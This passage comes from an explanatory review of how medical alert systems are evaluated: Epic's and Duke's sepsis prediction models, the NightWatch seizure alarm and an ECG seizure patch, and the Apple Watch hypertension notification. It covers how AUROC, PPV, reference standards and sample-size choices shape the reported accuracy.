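The AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 was calculated per patient, and calculating it per score gives lower values. Suppose a patient's score rises above the threshold for two hours on Monday, drops below it, then rises above it again three hours before sepsis begins on Thursday and stays there.

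This is one success when counted per patient. When counted per score with an eight-hour window, the model's sensitivity is only 38%, because 12 of the 32 scores it produced in the eight hours before the sepsis were above the threshold. The eight high scores on Monday count as false positives, so the PPV is 12 out of 20, or 60%.

The first count suits a hospital that uses the model to put patients on a watchlist, while the second suits a nurse who gets an alert and has to decide whether that patient is about to become septic.

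Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 on 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts, 1,049 of them with sepsis. They ran it silently, without local tuning, at a threshold of 25, Epic's recommended starting point. Per patient, the AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. Per score, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

They argue that the per-patient figure is also biased. For a patient with sepsis, the figure uses the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, which ignores any earlier false alerts. For everyone else, it uses the highest score of the whole stay. Patients with sepsis stayed for a median of 6.8 days, but those without it typically left after 4.7 hours and so had little time to set off a false alert.

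This bias can also lower the measured AUROC. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) tested a different model on 40,132 stays in Berlin intensive care units. Patients without sepsis often had longer recordings than septic patients had before their sepsis began. A longer recording is more likely to include a high score by chance. When the researchers matched the two groups for time, the per-patient AUROC rose by 0.08.

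In the four-site study, the AUROC per score, with a 12-hour window, was 0.04 to 0.07 lower than the AUROC per encounter, compared with 0.24 lower at Tufts. Dutta and colleagues found a drop of 0.05, from 0.89 to 0.84, with an eight-hour window.

Local tuning is one possible reason, since the sites with small drops had all tuned the model and Tufts had not. But the studies also calculated AUROC differently. Tuttle and colleagues calculated an AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, so they compared only patients who had been in hospital equally long. The other two studies seem to have pooled the scores from all hours. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began within the first 12 hours, and scores were far more likely to pass the threshold in the first two hours than later. A model that gave everyone a higher score soon after arrival would do fairly well in a pooled comparison but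 gain nothing in an hour-by-hour one.

Running both calculations on the same data would be an easy way to check which explanation matters more. For now, the Tufts result is weak evidence that untuned models are worse, because its per-patient AUROC of 0.86 falls in the middle of the range for the four tuned sites. None of these studies ran tuned and untuned versions of version 2 on the same patients.

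Staff would notice the false alerts under either method. At the four sites, the PPV per score was 3% to 5% for sepsis within 12 hours, or 21 to 35 high scores for each correct one. The burden was worse with version 1. Singh estimated that staff who responded only to a patient's first alert would evaluate eight patients for each case of sepsis, but Hospital Pharmacy Europe reports an estimate of 109 if they followed the model's alerts.

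### What muting does

When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC per score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think this happens because patients who will develop sepsis often set off a false alert early in their stay, which blocks a useful alert later.

This probably makes muting look worse than it is. Muting doesn't change how the model ranks patients, so the AUROC can fall only because the analysis drops or discounts the muted hours. Those hours come from patients who had just scored highest, so without them the AUROC mostly reflects how well the model detects sepsis in patients whose scores had stayed low. Blocking a repeat alert also does little harm if the first one already led staff to watch the patient closely.

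A hospital that uses muting could shorten the mute, or let an alert through when a score rises well above its earlier level. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute substantially reduced alerts at their four sites, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

### Three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues tuned the model more carefully than most hospitals could. Epic determined the model's design and inputs. The Mass General Brigham team matched each input to the right field in its own records, then trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from January to May 2023. They tested it silently, without changing it, on 198,494 encounters from March to August 2024. The AUROC held steady from week to week.

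The team scored the same alerts against three definitions of sepsis. Sepsis-3, which they had used to train the model, requires organ damage around the time that staff order cultures and antibiotics. SEP-1, the basis of US hospital quality reporting, requires organ damage together with signs of inflammation such as fever or a fast pulse. The Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed to track sepsis nationally, requires organ damage and a longer course of antibiotics.

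| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| PPV | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median lead time | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The PPV and lead time rows use the threshold that gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity for each definition. For Sepsis-3 this was a score of 9, which 21% of all encounters reached.

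Surprisingly, the model had its highest AUROC on SEP-1, a definition it was not trained on. SEP-1 cases may be easier to detect because the definition relies heavily on vital signs and blood tests, which the model receives directly. But they were the rarest, so most hospitals would get fewer correct alerts under SEP-1 than under Sepsis-3. A vendor could correctly quote an AUROC of 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85 for the same software on the same patients, depending on the definition of sepsis.

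Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event also count only patients for whom staff ordered cultures and antibiotics, so someone whose sepsis nobody recognised is recorded as not having it. If the model flags that patient, the alert counts as false. An early-warning system is supposed to help these patients, but a reference standard based on doctors' orders can't show whether it does. Expert review of individual records could, but would be slow for hundreds of thousands of encounters.

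Version 2 seems to depend less than version 1 on what doctors have already noticed. At the four sites, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when researchers used only the scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors order when they suspect that organs are short of oxygen). Dutta and colleagues also report no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis, but the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only the scores from before the first lactate order. A doctor who orders lactate is often already thinking of sepsis, so a hospital should ask for this figure too.

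None of these studies measured whether the alerts saved lives, and Wong and colleagues leave that to further research.

### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Some models keep their accuracy in a new hospital without tuning. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina trained a neural network called Sepsis Watch on its patients from October 2014 to December 2015 and has used it since November 2018. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, ran it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at the four emergency departments of Summa Health, an Ohio hospital system. The AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96.

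By contrast, the Berlin researchers' neural network had an AUROC of 0.84 on the American intensive care data it came from but only 0.67 in Berlin, although the definition of sepsis also differed because the Berlin records lacked culture results. At a threshold that caught 80% of the time points before sepsis, each Berlin patient without sepsis would have set off 0.55 alarms an hour, or about 13 a day, compared with 0.25 an hour in the American data.

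Sepsis Watch had an easier test. The Ohio evaluation used stored records rather than live ones, covered only the first 36 hours after arrival, when sepsis seems easier to predict, and included people who went home from the emergency department. Most of the authors, including the lead researcher, work at Duke, so the evaluation was not independent in the way that tests of Epic's model have been. It is also unclear how much accuracy the model lost between Duke and Ohio, because the preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives its AUROC at Duke as 0.88 and 0.94 in one place and 0.83 in another.

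The model's precision-recall figures are much lower. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises PPV across all levels of sensitivity, and random guessing would score about the same as the prevalence. Sepsis occurred in 3.4% of the Ohio encounters, so the baseline is about 0.03. Sepsis Watch scored between 0.18 and 0.25, which is much better than guessing but still means that most alerts are false.

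With its threshold set to catch 60% of cases, Sepsis Watch had a PPV between 16% and 24%. Version 2 of Epic's model had a PPV between 13% and 26% at its four sites, so a similar share of each system's alerts would have been correct, despite Sepsis Watch's higher AUROC.

The standalone emergency department in the town of Green had the highest AUROC but the lowest precision-recall score, probably because fewer of its patients had sepsis. If Sepsis Watch were set so that one in five alerts was correct at each site, it would catch 27% of sepsis cases at Green, compared with 76% at the main emergency department in Akron.

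The preprint gives two figures for how many alerts staff in the Akron department would receive, seven a day in one place and 29 in another, at almost the same PPV. The higher figure is more plausible. The department saw about 166 patients a day, of whom five or six would be expected to have sepsis. Catching 76% of them would take more than 20 alerts a day if one alert in five were correct. Valan and colleagues recommend that each hospital set its threshold after a silent trial, in which its own staff check whether the flagged patients are worth a visit.

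## Seizure alarms tested in family homes

A seizure alarm at home usually has to wake a parent in another room, whereas a nurse who gets a sepsis alert is already on the ward. Families want these alarms mainly because of tonic-clonic seizures, in which the body stiffens and then jerks. These can cause injuries and, rarely, sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP). *Automated seizure detection using wearable devices* (Beniczky, Wiebe and colleagues, 2021), a guideline for two international medical societies, cites a 27-fold higher risk of SUDEP in people who had a tonic-clonic seizure in the past year, and a 67-fold higher risk in those who also don't share a bedroom.

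Home seizure alarms mostly rely on movement, pulse or other signals from outside the brain, because few people could sleep for months with EEG electrodes glued to their scalp.

### Five phases of testing

Beniczky and Ryvlin (2018), in *Standards for testing and clinical validation of seizure detection devices*, sorted studies of these devices into five phases based on each study's participants, recordings, data analysis and reference standard.

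| Phase | Purpose | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First work on a new method | Often stored recordings from ordinary hospital equipment |
| 1 | Proof of principle | Small groups; developers often train and test on the same data |
| 2 | Test of a dedicated device | Often analysis after the event, with several thresholds tried |
| 3 | Confirmation of accuracy and safety | At least 20 patients with seizures and 30 seizures, several centres, a fixed algorithm and threshold, and detection in real time |
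| 4 | Use in the field | Patients' homes, with attention to whether people can and will use the device |

The phase 3 rules amount to prospective validation. Because the device runs live, the test also exposes flat batteries and lost connections. Experts decide from video, alone or with EEG, whether a seizure happened. They should do this blinded, without knowing when the device raised an alarm.

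Few studies test seizure alarms in family homes. *Ictal autonomic changes as a tool for seizure detection* (Van Westrhenen, De Cooman and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 21 studies of detectors that use heart rate, sweating and similar signals. It classed three as phase 0, 17 as phase 1 and one as phase 2. Ten of the 21 had trained and tested the algorithm on the same data. Beniczky and colleagues reviewed all kinds of wearable detector and found 28 studies in phase 2 or above. Only three were in phase 3 and two in phase 4, with one study counted in both.

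A higher-phase study doesn't always give better evidence of accuracy. One of the two phase 4 studies followed 71 users of a wrist sensor and reported a median sensitivity of 90%, but it relied on seizure diaries. Diaries leave out seizures that nobody noticed, which makes a device look more accurate than it is. According to Beniczky and colleagues, patients in monitoring units fail to recognise 47% to 63% of their seizures, and 86% of those that happen at night.

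### NightWatch before the home trial

The other phase 4 study tested NightWatch, a sensor that children and adults with epilepsy wear on the upper arm during sleep. It uses light to measure the pulse and an accelerometer to measure movement. An alarm sounds at a base station near the caregiver if the heart rate climbs fast or passes a threshold, or if the arm keeps moving rhythmically. If the pulse signal is poor, the device relies on movement alone.

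Arends and colleagues published that study in 2018. It took place in residential care, where staff are on hand, and recorded 809 seizures in 28 people. The device detected 81% of the tonic-clonic seizures. The median sensitivity per person for all major seizures was 86%, and the median false alarm rate was 0.25 a night. Beniczky and colleagues' table gives 0.03 a night, which is probably the hourly rate. Fourteen of the patients had taken part in an earlier phase 1 study. The recordings were new, but one person's seizures tend to look alike, so the test was easier than one on new patients.

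A later test in children produced up to 0.2 false alarms an hour, or more than two in a 12-hour night. The developers adjusted the algorithm and calculated that this would bring the false alarm rate close to the adult rate without losing much sensitivity. Such a calculation needs to be checked on new patients, as the home trial did.

### Two months in 53 bedrooms

*Uncovering the value of autonomic signs and seizure detection in epilepsy care* (Van Westrhenen, 2023) describes the trial in detail. Three Dutch epilepsy centres recruited children aged 4 to 16 who lived at home and had at least one major nighttime seizure a week. Major seizures were tonic-clonic seizures, tonic seizures (stiffening without jerking) lasting more than 30 seconds, hyperkinetic seizures (with violent movement), and a mixed group of similar events. Each family spent two months without a seizure alarm and then two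 months with NightWatch, while a camera filmed the child's bed.

The 53 children provided 2,310 nights (28,173 hours) of usable recordings, which included 552 major seizures. NightWatch detected 492 of them (89%). The median sensitivity per child was 100%, but sensitivity ranged from 46% to 100% across children. NightWatch detected 94% of tonic-clonic seizures but only 16 of 30 tonic seizures.

The median false alarm rate was 0.04 an hour, or roughly one every two nights, as the recordings averaged about 12 hours a night. The highest rate was 0.53 an hour, or six or seven a night, which few parents would put up with for long. Children with learning disabilities had a median rate of 0.05 an hour, compared with 0.02 for other children. Van Westrhenen suggests restless sleep and body rocking as reasons for the difference.

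The median PPV was 24%, so in a typical family about three alarms in four were false. This follows almost directly from the other figures, since a child with one major seizure a week and a false alarm every second night has about 3.5 false alarms for each true one, or a PPV of 22%. But 469 of the 1,642 false alarms were responses to smaller seizures. If parents also want to know about those, 45% of all alarms were useful.

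LivAssured, the company that makes NightWatch, has an exclusive licence to use the trial data commercially. According to the trial paper, *Multimodal nocturnal seizure detection in children with epilepsy* (2023), LivAssured had no role in the trial's design or analysis, and none of the authors has a financial interest in the company.

### The seizures nobody looked for

The reported sensitivity depends on how the researchers found the seizures that NightWatch missed. Trial nurses checked the video for every alarm, every seizure in the parents' diaries and every event flagged by a separate video-analysis program. They watched only 5% of the recorded hours in full. In the other 95%, a seizure went uncounted if neither NightWatch nor the program detected it and the parents slept through it.

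The program was unreliable as a safety net, with a median sensitivity of 30% for major seizures. It had worked well in earlier studies, but the cameras in this trial recorded at an unsteady frame rate, and the program needs a steady one to measure how fast a movement repeats.

Van Westrhenen argues that the team probably found most of the seizures. The fully watched hours contained 25 seizures, which scales up to 500 for the whole trial, and the team found 552. But in their full viewing, the nurses found 13 seizures that NightWatch had missed. If these are among the 25, as seems likely from the figures, the device caught 12 of the 25 seizures (48%) in the fully watched hours.

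Thirteen missed seizures in 5% of the recording would mean about 260 in all of it, instead of the 60 that the team counted:

$$\frac{492}{492 + 260} \approx 65\%$$

This estimate is rough because the thirteen seizures could easily come from one or two children, in which case the true sensitivity may be well above 65%. There is also less doubt about tonic-clonic seizures, because the sensor is designed to detect their long rhythmic jerking. Still, the 89% is better read as an upper estimate, and watching another 10% of the nights would show how far off it is.

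### What the parents did

Parents' stress fell slightly, from an average of 8.0 before the device to 7.1 after it (p = 0.032), on a 13-point scale where 7 or more means high stress. Sleep and quality of life didn't change significantly.

The stress result may have little to do with the device. Every child had at least one major seizure a week on entry, yet 19 of the 53 had none during the two months with NightWatch. Families tend to join a trial when seizures are frequent, and frequent seizures often ease on their own. Doctors also raised the medication doses of 15 children during those months. Because the trial had no comparison group, it can't separate these effects from the alarm's. Only 25 caregivers completed all the questionnaires. Van Westrhenen cites an earlier study that randomly gave families either a seizure alarm or an ordinary audio baby monitor. Parents' quality of life improved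 in both groups.

The same problem affects the trial's cost analysis, *An economic evaluation of the NightWatch for children with refractory epilepsy* (2022). Average costs to society fell from €3,238 to €2,463 per child between the two periods, mostly because of lower health care costs. Fewer seizures would also have reduced those costs.

Families could keep the device afterwards for €750, half the normal price. Of the 22 caregivers who answered, 7 wanted to and 11 did not. The most common reason for declining was that the child now had fewer seizures, followed by false alarms. In interviews, parents seemed to care more about how they coped with their child's care than about the device's accuracy. Some found the device a useful backup but still feared losing their child.

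A seizure alarm can only help if someone comes. *How often do caregivers attend their child* (2025) used the trial videos to check whether a caregiver reached the child within 15 minutes of an alarm. Caregivers did so for 64% of 461 true alarms. The median child got a visit after every true alarm, so the lower overall figure comes from a minority of families, often those whose children had many seizures. The median child got a visit after 50% of false alarms. Nine caregivers always came and two never did.

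If 64% holds for all the detected seizures, a caregiver came to about 57% of the major seizures the team knew of. The 15-minute limit is also generous. In Van Westrhenen and colleagues' 2018 review, SUDEP occurred an average of 10 minutes after a seizure, with a range of 2 to 17, and the guideline recommends alarms where help can arrive within five minutes. Caregivers were much more likely to come if the seizure made a noise. Some might have woken without the device, so the number of visits may overstate what the alarm added.

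### US clearance and the current evidence

On July 12, 2025, the FDA cleared NightWatch+ US, a version of the device with the same detection algorithm, as a prescription aid for children aged 4 to 16. Innolitics has published the clearance letter and LivAssured's summary of its evidence, in which the clinical evidence is the home trial. LivAssured argued that the device is equivalent to Embrace, Empatica's wristband, which was already on the US market.

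The Embrace trial used video-EEG as its reference standard, while the NightWatch trial used only video. In its summary, LivAssured calls video equally robust, "provided the whole dataset is reviewed", but nurses fully screened only 5% of the nights in the trial it describes. NightWatch's clearance also covers tonic seizures lasting more than 30 seconds, although the device missed about half of them.

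The home trial had no performance goals set in advance, apart from the 80% sensitivity the researchers assumed when planning the trial's size. According to *Prospective Study of a Multimodal Convulsive Seizure Detection Wearable System*, Empatica's hospital trial did have such goals. For children and adults separately, the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity had to be above 70%, and there had to be fewer than two false alarms a day. Setting goals in advance guards against researchers deciding afterwards that whatever result they got was good enough.

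Zhao and Wang (2026), in *The research progress of wearable digital health technologies in epilepsy management*, report that commercial wearables detect 76% to 95% of convulsive seizures and give 0.1 to 2.5 false alarms a day, with more false alarms in children than in adults. Goldenholz, Karoly and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum clinical utility standards for wearable seizure detectors*, note that there is no clear guideline on how accurate a device has to be. Parents' preferences are one starting point for setting a standard. Van Westrhenen describes a survey of 49 parents in which most would accept extra false alarms to avoid missed seizures, especially if their child had seizures rarely.

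### A heart sensor tested in hospital

Many seizures involve little movement, so an arm sensor can miss them. Jeppesen, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Seizure detection using wearable electrocardiogram connected to a smartphone*, tested a chest patch that records the heart's electrical activity (an electrocardiogram, or ECG). Software on a phone looks for the sudden shift in heartbeat timing that often comes with a seizure. It sets each patient's threshold 5% above the highest value from the first 24 hours. During that day the researchers asked patients to pedal hard on an exercise bike, do mental arithmetic and watch a horror film, so that the threshold would allow for ordinary exertion and fright.

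This phase 3 study in two Danish hospitals used a fixed algorithm and real-time alarms, and the experts who read the video-EEG did not see the heart analysis. Of 101 patients, 36 had seizures. The algorithm detected 38 of 42 seizures (90.5%), including all 19 tonic-clonic seizures and 19 of the 23 that stayed in one part of the brain. The result for seizures that stayed in one part of the brain is more valuable because the 2021 guideline had recommended wearables only for tonic-clonic seizures.

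However, the 42 seizures came from only 17 of the 36 patients (47.2%), whom the researchers counted as eligible because their heart rate changed by more than 50 beats a minute in their first recorded seizure. Among the other 19 patients, the algorithm detected 12 of 73 seizures (16.4%). Across all 36 patients with seizures, it detected 50 of 115 (43%).

The 90.5% is a fair figure for the patients the device is meant for, and the researchers had set the rule in advance. But doctors can't apply the rule to a new patient until they have measured that patient's heart rate during a seizure. Jeppesen and colleagues suggest using an ordinary smartwatch for this. Selecting patients this way also leaves the study with fewer than the 20 that phase 3 requires, if only those behind the main result count.

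| | NightWatch | ECG patch |
|---|---|---|
| Phase and setting | 4, family homes | 3, two hospitals |
| People behind the sensitivity figure | About 33 children | 17 patients |
| Major or eligible seizures | 552 | 42 |
| Overall sensitivity | 89% | 90.5% |
| Median false alarms | 0.04 an hour, at night | 1.1 a day |
| Reference standard | Video, 5% watched in full | Video-EEG |

Four patients produced 65 of the 90 false alarms (72%). Two of them had skipped the exercise bike, so their thresholds were probably too low. Because the false alarms were so concentrated, almost nobody in the study had a rate close to the mean of 2.5 a day. A doctor could more usefully tell patients that most of them will have about one a day or fewer, and a few will have many.

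After each alarm, the phone also asks the patient to solve a sum and remember something, and lets the patient or a caregiver cancel the alarm. Jeppesen and colleagues report that this cancelled all false alarms, but that counts only the 47 that someone responded to, out of 57 that occurred while the test was switched on. Cancelling should make seizure counts more reliable, but the alarm has already gone off by then. The phone stayed silent at night to avoid waking patients, so the study didn't test night-time alarms, which matter most for preventing deaths.

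Sixteen of the 101 patients asked to have the patch removed early, 14 of them because of skin irritation. Hospital staff failed to follow up eight technical warnings properly, which led to three gaps in monitoring of more than 15 hours each. A family at home would have neither trained staff nor a spare device.

### How many seizures a study needs

The ECG patch detected 38 of 42 seizures, but in another 42 of the same kind it might detect 35 or 41. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. A standard method (Wilson's) gives an interval of roughly 78% to 96%, and the slightly more cautious method used by Jeppesen and colleagues gives 77.4% to 97.3%. So the patch might miss one eligible seizure in 25 or more than one in five. It detected all 19 tonic-clonic seizures, but even that result is compatible with a true sensitivity of 82%.

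The phase 3 minimum of 30 seizures gives an even less precise estimate. If a device detected 27 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would be about 74% to 97%.

To plan a study, researchers choose the sensitivity they expect, p, and the margin of error they can accept, d. The number of events they need is about:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p \,(1-p)}{d^2}$$

An expected sensitivity of 90% with a margin of five points either way requires 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.0025, or about 138 events. The NightWatch team assumed 80% sensitivity and a margin of four points, and the same formula gives the 384 seizures in their plan.

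The formula assumes that the events are independent, and seizures usually aren't. If the sensor misses one of a child's seizures because the arm barely moves, it will probably miss the next one too. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, a factor by which they multiply the sample size:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here m is the number of seizures per person, and ρ (the intraclass correlation) measures how alike one person's results are. ρ is 0 if results for seizures in the same person are no more alike than results for seizures in different people, and 1 if the device detects either all of a person's seizures or none.

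In the home trial, children who had any seizures had about 17 each on average. If the intraclass correlation ρ were 0.2, a value chosen for illustration, the design effect would be 1 + 16 × 0.2 = 4.2, and the number of seizures required would rise from 138 to about 580.

The design effect increases further when some people have many more seizures than others. One child had 147 of the 552 seizures, so the pooled sensitivity depends heavily on how well the sensor works for that child. With unequal groups, m becomes an average that gives more weight to people with many seizures, and in this trial it is at least 48. With ρ still at 0.2, the design effect is more than 10, and the 552 seizures provide about as much information as 53 independent ones.

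Averaging over children, as the SzCORE rules do over patients, avoids this dependence on one child. The average sensitivity per child was 90%, with an interval of 84% to 95%. About 115 independent seizures would give an interval that wide. Recruiting more children therefore usually helps more than recording the same children for longer. If each child had one seizure a week for nine weeks and ρ were 0.2, the design effect would be 2.6, and the researchers would need about 360 seizures from 40 children.

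Tests of hospital sepsis scores are limited instead by how few patients develop sepsis. Clustering matters less than it does for seizure alarms, because most patients have at most one sepsis episode per stay. At a 3.3% event rate, about the sepsis rate in the Tufts test of Epic's model, a study needs about 4,200 encounters to collect 138 events.

Sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP) is too rare to be a practical outcome for a trial. Van Westrhenen puts its frequency at about one death per 1,000 adults with epilepsy a year. To show that an alarm halves that rate, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, researchers would need to follow about 47,000 people with the alarm and 47,000 without it for a year. Van Westrhenen suggests comparing death rates in large existing groups of users and non-users. This is feasible, but families who buy an alarm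 may also watch their child more or less closely than other families do.

### Running a trial in someone's bedroom

The NightWatch team could follow only families who let them film a child's bed for two months. Of 85 eligible children, 60 joined, and seven withdrew before the device arrived. Parents, usually both, gave written consent, as did children aged 12 or over who were able to. Families who refuse a camera may have different homes and routines, and video is hard to replace. Bruno, Böttcher and colleagues (2021), in *Wearable devices for seizure detection*, note that sharing even anonymised data with other research groups needs separate approval. Bedroom video is very hard to anonymise, so outsiders would struggle to check the nurses' labels.

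The entry rules also shaped the results. The team excluded children with movement disorders, who would probably have had more false alarms. At first it also excluded children with darker skin because it assumed the light-based pulse sensor would work less well on them. It dropped this rule after 42 children had joined, once a separate check showed that the sensor worked on all skin tones.

The analysis also leaves out many nights. If all 53 children had worn the sensor every night for nine weeks, the trial would have had about 3,300 nights. The team recorded 2,551 and excluded 241 of those, mostly because of missing or poor video. Camera trouble doesn't make the sensor look better or worse. But on 27 of the excluded nights, the pulse signal was poor and caregivers hadn't responded to the device's prompt to reposition it. Those nights are part of everyday use, and so are the nights when nobody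 put the sensor on.

Video can replace EEG for obvious convulsions, but van Westrhenen expects reviewers to be less reliable for seizures that resemble ordinary restlessness in sleep. Each night in the fully watched sample had only one reviewer.

A stronger trial would keep this one's fixed algorithm, new patients, two months of real use and nurses who didn't know when the alarm had sounded. It would also have two people watch a random sample of nights in full, spread over all the children, and use the misses in those nights to correct the overall sensitivity. The researchers could measure each child's seizure rate before enrolment instead of relying on the parents' account, since a third of the children had no major seizures while wearing the device.

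To learn whether the alarm helps parents, researchers could randomly assign half the families to start using it two months later. Both groups would have the same chance of a period with fewer seizures or a change in medication, so it would be much easier to attribute a difference in parents' stress or sleep to the alarm.

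## Smartwatch alerts for high blood pressure

The parents in the NightWatch trial knew their children had seizures, but high blood pressure (hypertension) rarely causes symptoms, and Apple (2025) cites an estimate that about half of the adults who have it don't know. In September 2025, the FDA cleared an Apple Watch feature that looks for signs of hypertension and notifies the wearer. In Apple's main study, the feature detected 41% of people with undiagnosed hypertension, so most people with the condition would get no alert.

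### One decision every 30 days

The watch uses the same optical pulse signal (PPG) as wearables that estimate blood pressure in mm Hg, but it never shows a pressure reading. Every 30 days, it either notifies the wearer of possible hypertension or sends no alert. This is easier than tracking pressure from hour to hour. Hypertension lasts for years, so the software can average weeks of recordings to remove much of the noise from a loose strap or cold skin.

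About every two hours, the watch takes a 60-second piece of the signal and keeps it only if the accelerometer shows the wearer is sitting still. A neural network extracts pulse features from each piece, and simpler models turn these into a risk score. The software discards scores from sleep, averages the rest over the 30 days and compares the average with a threshold.

Apple trained the neural network to learn general patterns in the pulse, using recordings from more than 86,000 people but no blood pressure data. It then fitted the simpler models to data from people who had also measured their blood pressure at home with a cuff. According to the FDA's clearance file (2025), this group included over 9,800 people, and nobody's data appeared in more than one of the training, tuning and test sets. This separation avoids the data leakage that inflated results in many blood pressure studies.

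The feature is for adults aged 22 and over who have never had a diagnosis of hypertension and aren't pregnant.

### What Apple's study found

Apple then ran a separate study of 2,229 adults without a hypertension diagnosis. Some had no known risk factors, and others were at risk because of past blood pressure readings or for other reasons. Apple asked them to wear the watch for at least 12 hours a day for 30 days and to measure their blood pressure at home with an upper-arm cuff every morning and evening. The average cuff reading was the reference standard, with at least 130 mm Hg systolic or 80 mm Hg diastolic (the pressure between heartbeats) counting as hypertension.

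The results cover 1,863 people:

| Average home reading (mm Hg) | People | Alerted | Share alerted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: below 120 and below 80 | 970 | 46 | 4.7% |
| Elevated: 120 to 129 and below 80 | 308 | 53 | 17.2% |
| Stage 1 hypertension: 130 to 134 or 80 to 84 | 304 | 90 | 29.6% |
| Stage 2 hypertension: 135 or more, or 85 or more | 281 | 151 | 53.7% |

The watch alerted 241 of the 585 people with hypertension, a sensitivity of 41.2%, and did not alert 1,179 of the 1,278 people without it, a specificity of 92.3%. *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* (Lin, 2026) gives the first count as 214, but that would be a sensitivity of 36.6%, so the last two digits are probably swapped.

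Accuracy was 76%, while a watch that never alerted anyone would have scored 69%. Apple set the threshold to keep false alerts rare. The goals set before the study were a sensitivity of only 30% and a specificity of 90%, according to the *Review Summary* (2026) from PMDA, the Japanese regulator that approved the feature in November 2025.

More than half of the false alerts (53 of 99) went to people with elevated blood pressure, just below the limit for hypertension. Apple argues that these people may also benefit from seeing a doctor. That is reasonable, but 90 of the 241 correct alerts were also borderline, as they went to people just above the limit. If only stage 2 counted as hypertension, sensitivity would rise to 54%, but the PPV would fall from 71% to 44%.

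### Who dropped out of the results

The analysis leaves out 366 of the 2,229 participants (16%) because they had too little watch or cuff data or had seriously broken the study's rules. Participants needed at least 15 days of usable data to be included.

The percentages in Apple's paper imply that the analysis left out about 30% of Black participants and about a third of those with the darkest skin types, compared with 13% of white participants. Apple doesn't break down the reasons by group. The optical sensor may have had trouble with darker skin, or people may have stopped using the cuff. Apple's finding that race and skin tone made no meaningful difference therefore applies only to people who supplied enough data.

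These percentages need some caution because the table they come from has at least one error. It lists women as 43.1% of participants enrolled and 54.5% of those analysed, which would put about 1,015 women in the analysis when only about 961 had enrolled. The 43.1% may be the share of men.

According to the Japanese review, another 83 people had enough cuff readings but too little watch data for a decision. Apple counted the 15 with hypertension as missed cases and left the 68 without it out of the specificity calculation. Both choices are cautious, unlike dropping unusable recordings altogether, but they barely change the results. The review's counts differ slightly from Apple's, and its figure for sensitivity is 41.3%.

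The watch makes a new decision every 30 days, so the chance of getting at least one false alert grows over time. In a smaller study covering six 30-day periods, 86.4% of 187 people without hypertension never got an alert. If errors occurred at random, a specificity of 92.3% per period would leave only 62% without a false alert after six periods. The much smaller drop suggests that errors tend to recur in the same people. That limits how many people get false alerts, but it may also mean that a person whose hypertension the watch misses in the first month is likely to be missed again. The FDA's file doesn't report sensitivity over six periods.

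These figures are for the version cleared in 2025. The FDA also approved a plan that lets Apple retrain the model without a new application if the retrained version performs no worse than the original in tests. Christoffel (2026), in *watchOS 27 could make Apple Watch's important new health feature even better*, expected an improvement in the next software release.

### What an alert and silence mean for one person

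A likelihood ratio is the factor by which a test result changes the odds that someone has a condition. It comes directly from sensitivity and specificity:

$$\text{LR}_{\text{alert}} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1 - \text{specificity}} = \frac{0.412}{0.077} \approx 5.35$$

$$\text{LR}_{\text{silence}} = \frac{1 - \text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity}} = \frac{0.588}{0.923} \approx 0.64$$

A likelihood ratio of 1 would mean that the result gave no information about whether the wearer has high blood pressure. An alert multiplies the odds of high blood pressure by more than five, while the absence of an alert lowers them by only about a third.

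Suppose a person over 60 has a 45% chance of undiagnosed hypertension before putting on the watch. The odds are 0.45 / 0.55, or 0.82. After an alert, the odds are 0.82 × 5.35 = 4.4, which is a probability of 4.4 / 5.4, or about 81%. After 30 days without an alert, the odds are 0.82 × 0.64 = 0.52, which is a probability of about 34%.

In a group of 1,000 such people, 450 have hypertension. The watch alerts 185 of them and misses 265. It also alerts 42 of the 550 people without hypertension. Of the 773 people who get no alert, 265, or about one in three, have hypertension.

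### Cohen and colleagues' estimates for the United States

In February 2026, Jordana Cohen of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues published a research letter in JAMA that used a 2017 to 2020 national health survey to apply Apple's sensitivity and specificity figures to the US population. HCPLive's *Apple Watch Hypertension Notifications May Give False Reassurance* reports that 3,983 people in the survey, representing 127 million adults, fitted the feature's intended use.

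Overall, 69.1% of alerts would be correct, and 79% of people without an alert would be free of hypertension. The chances differ widely between groups, as University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability to Detect Undiagnosed High Blood Pressure* shows:

| Group | Chance of hypertension beforehand | After an alert | After no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
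| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 75% | 26% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |

An alert for someone under 30 is slightly more likely to be false than correct. Not getting an alert is more reassuring for this group than for any older group, but mainly because few people under 30 have hypertension.

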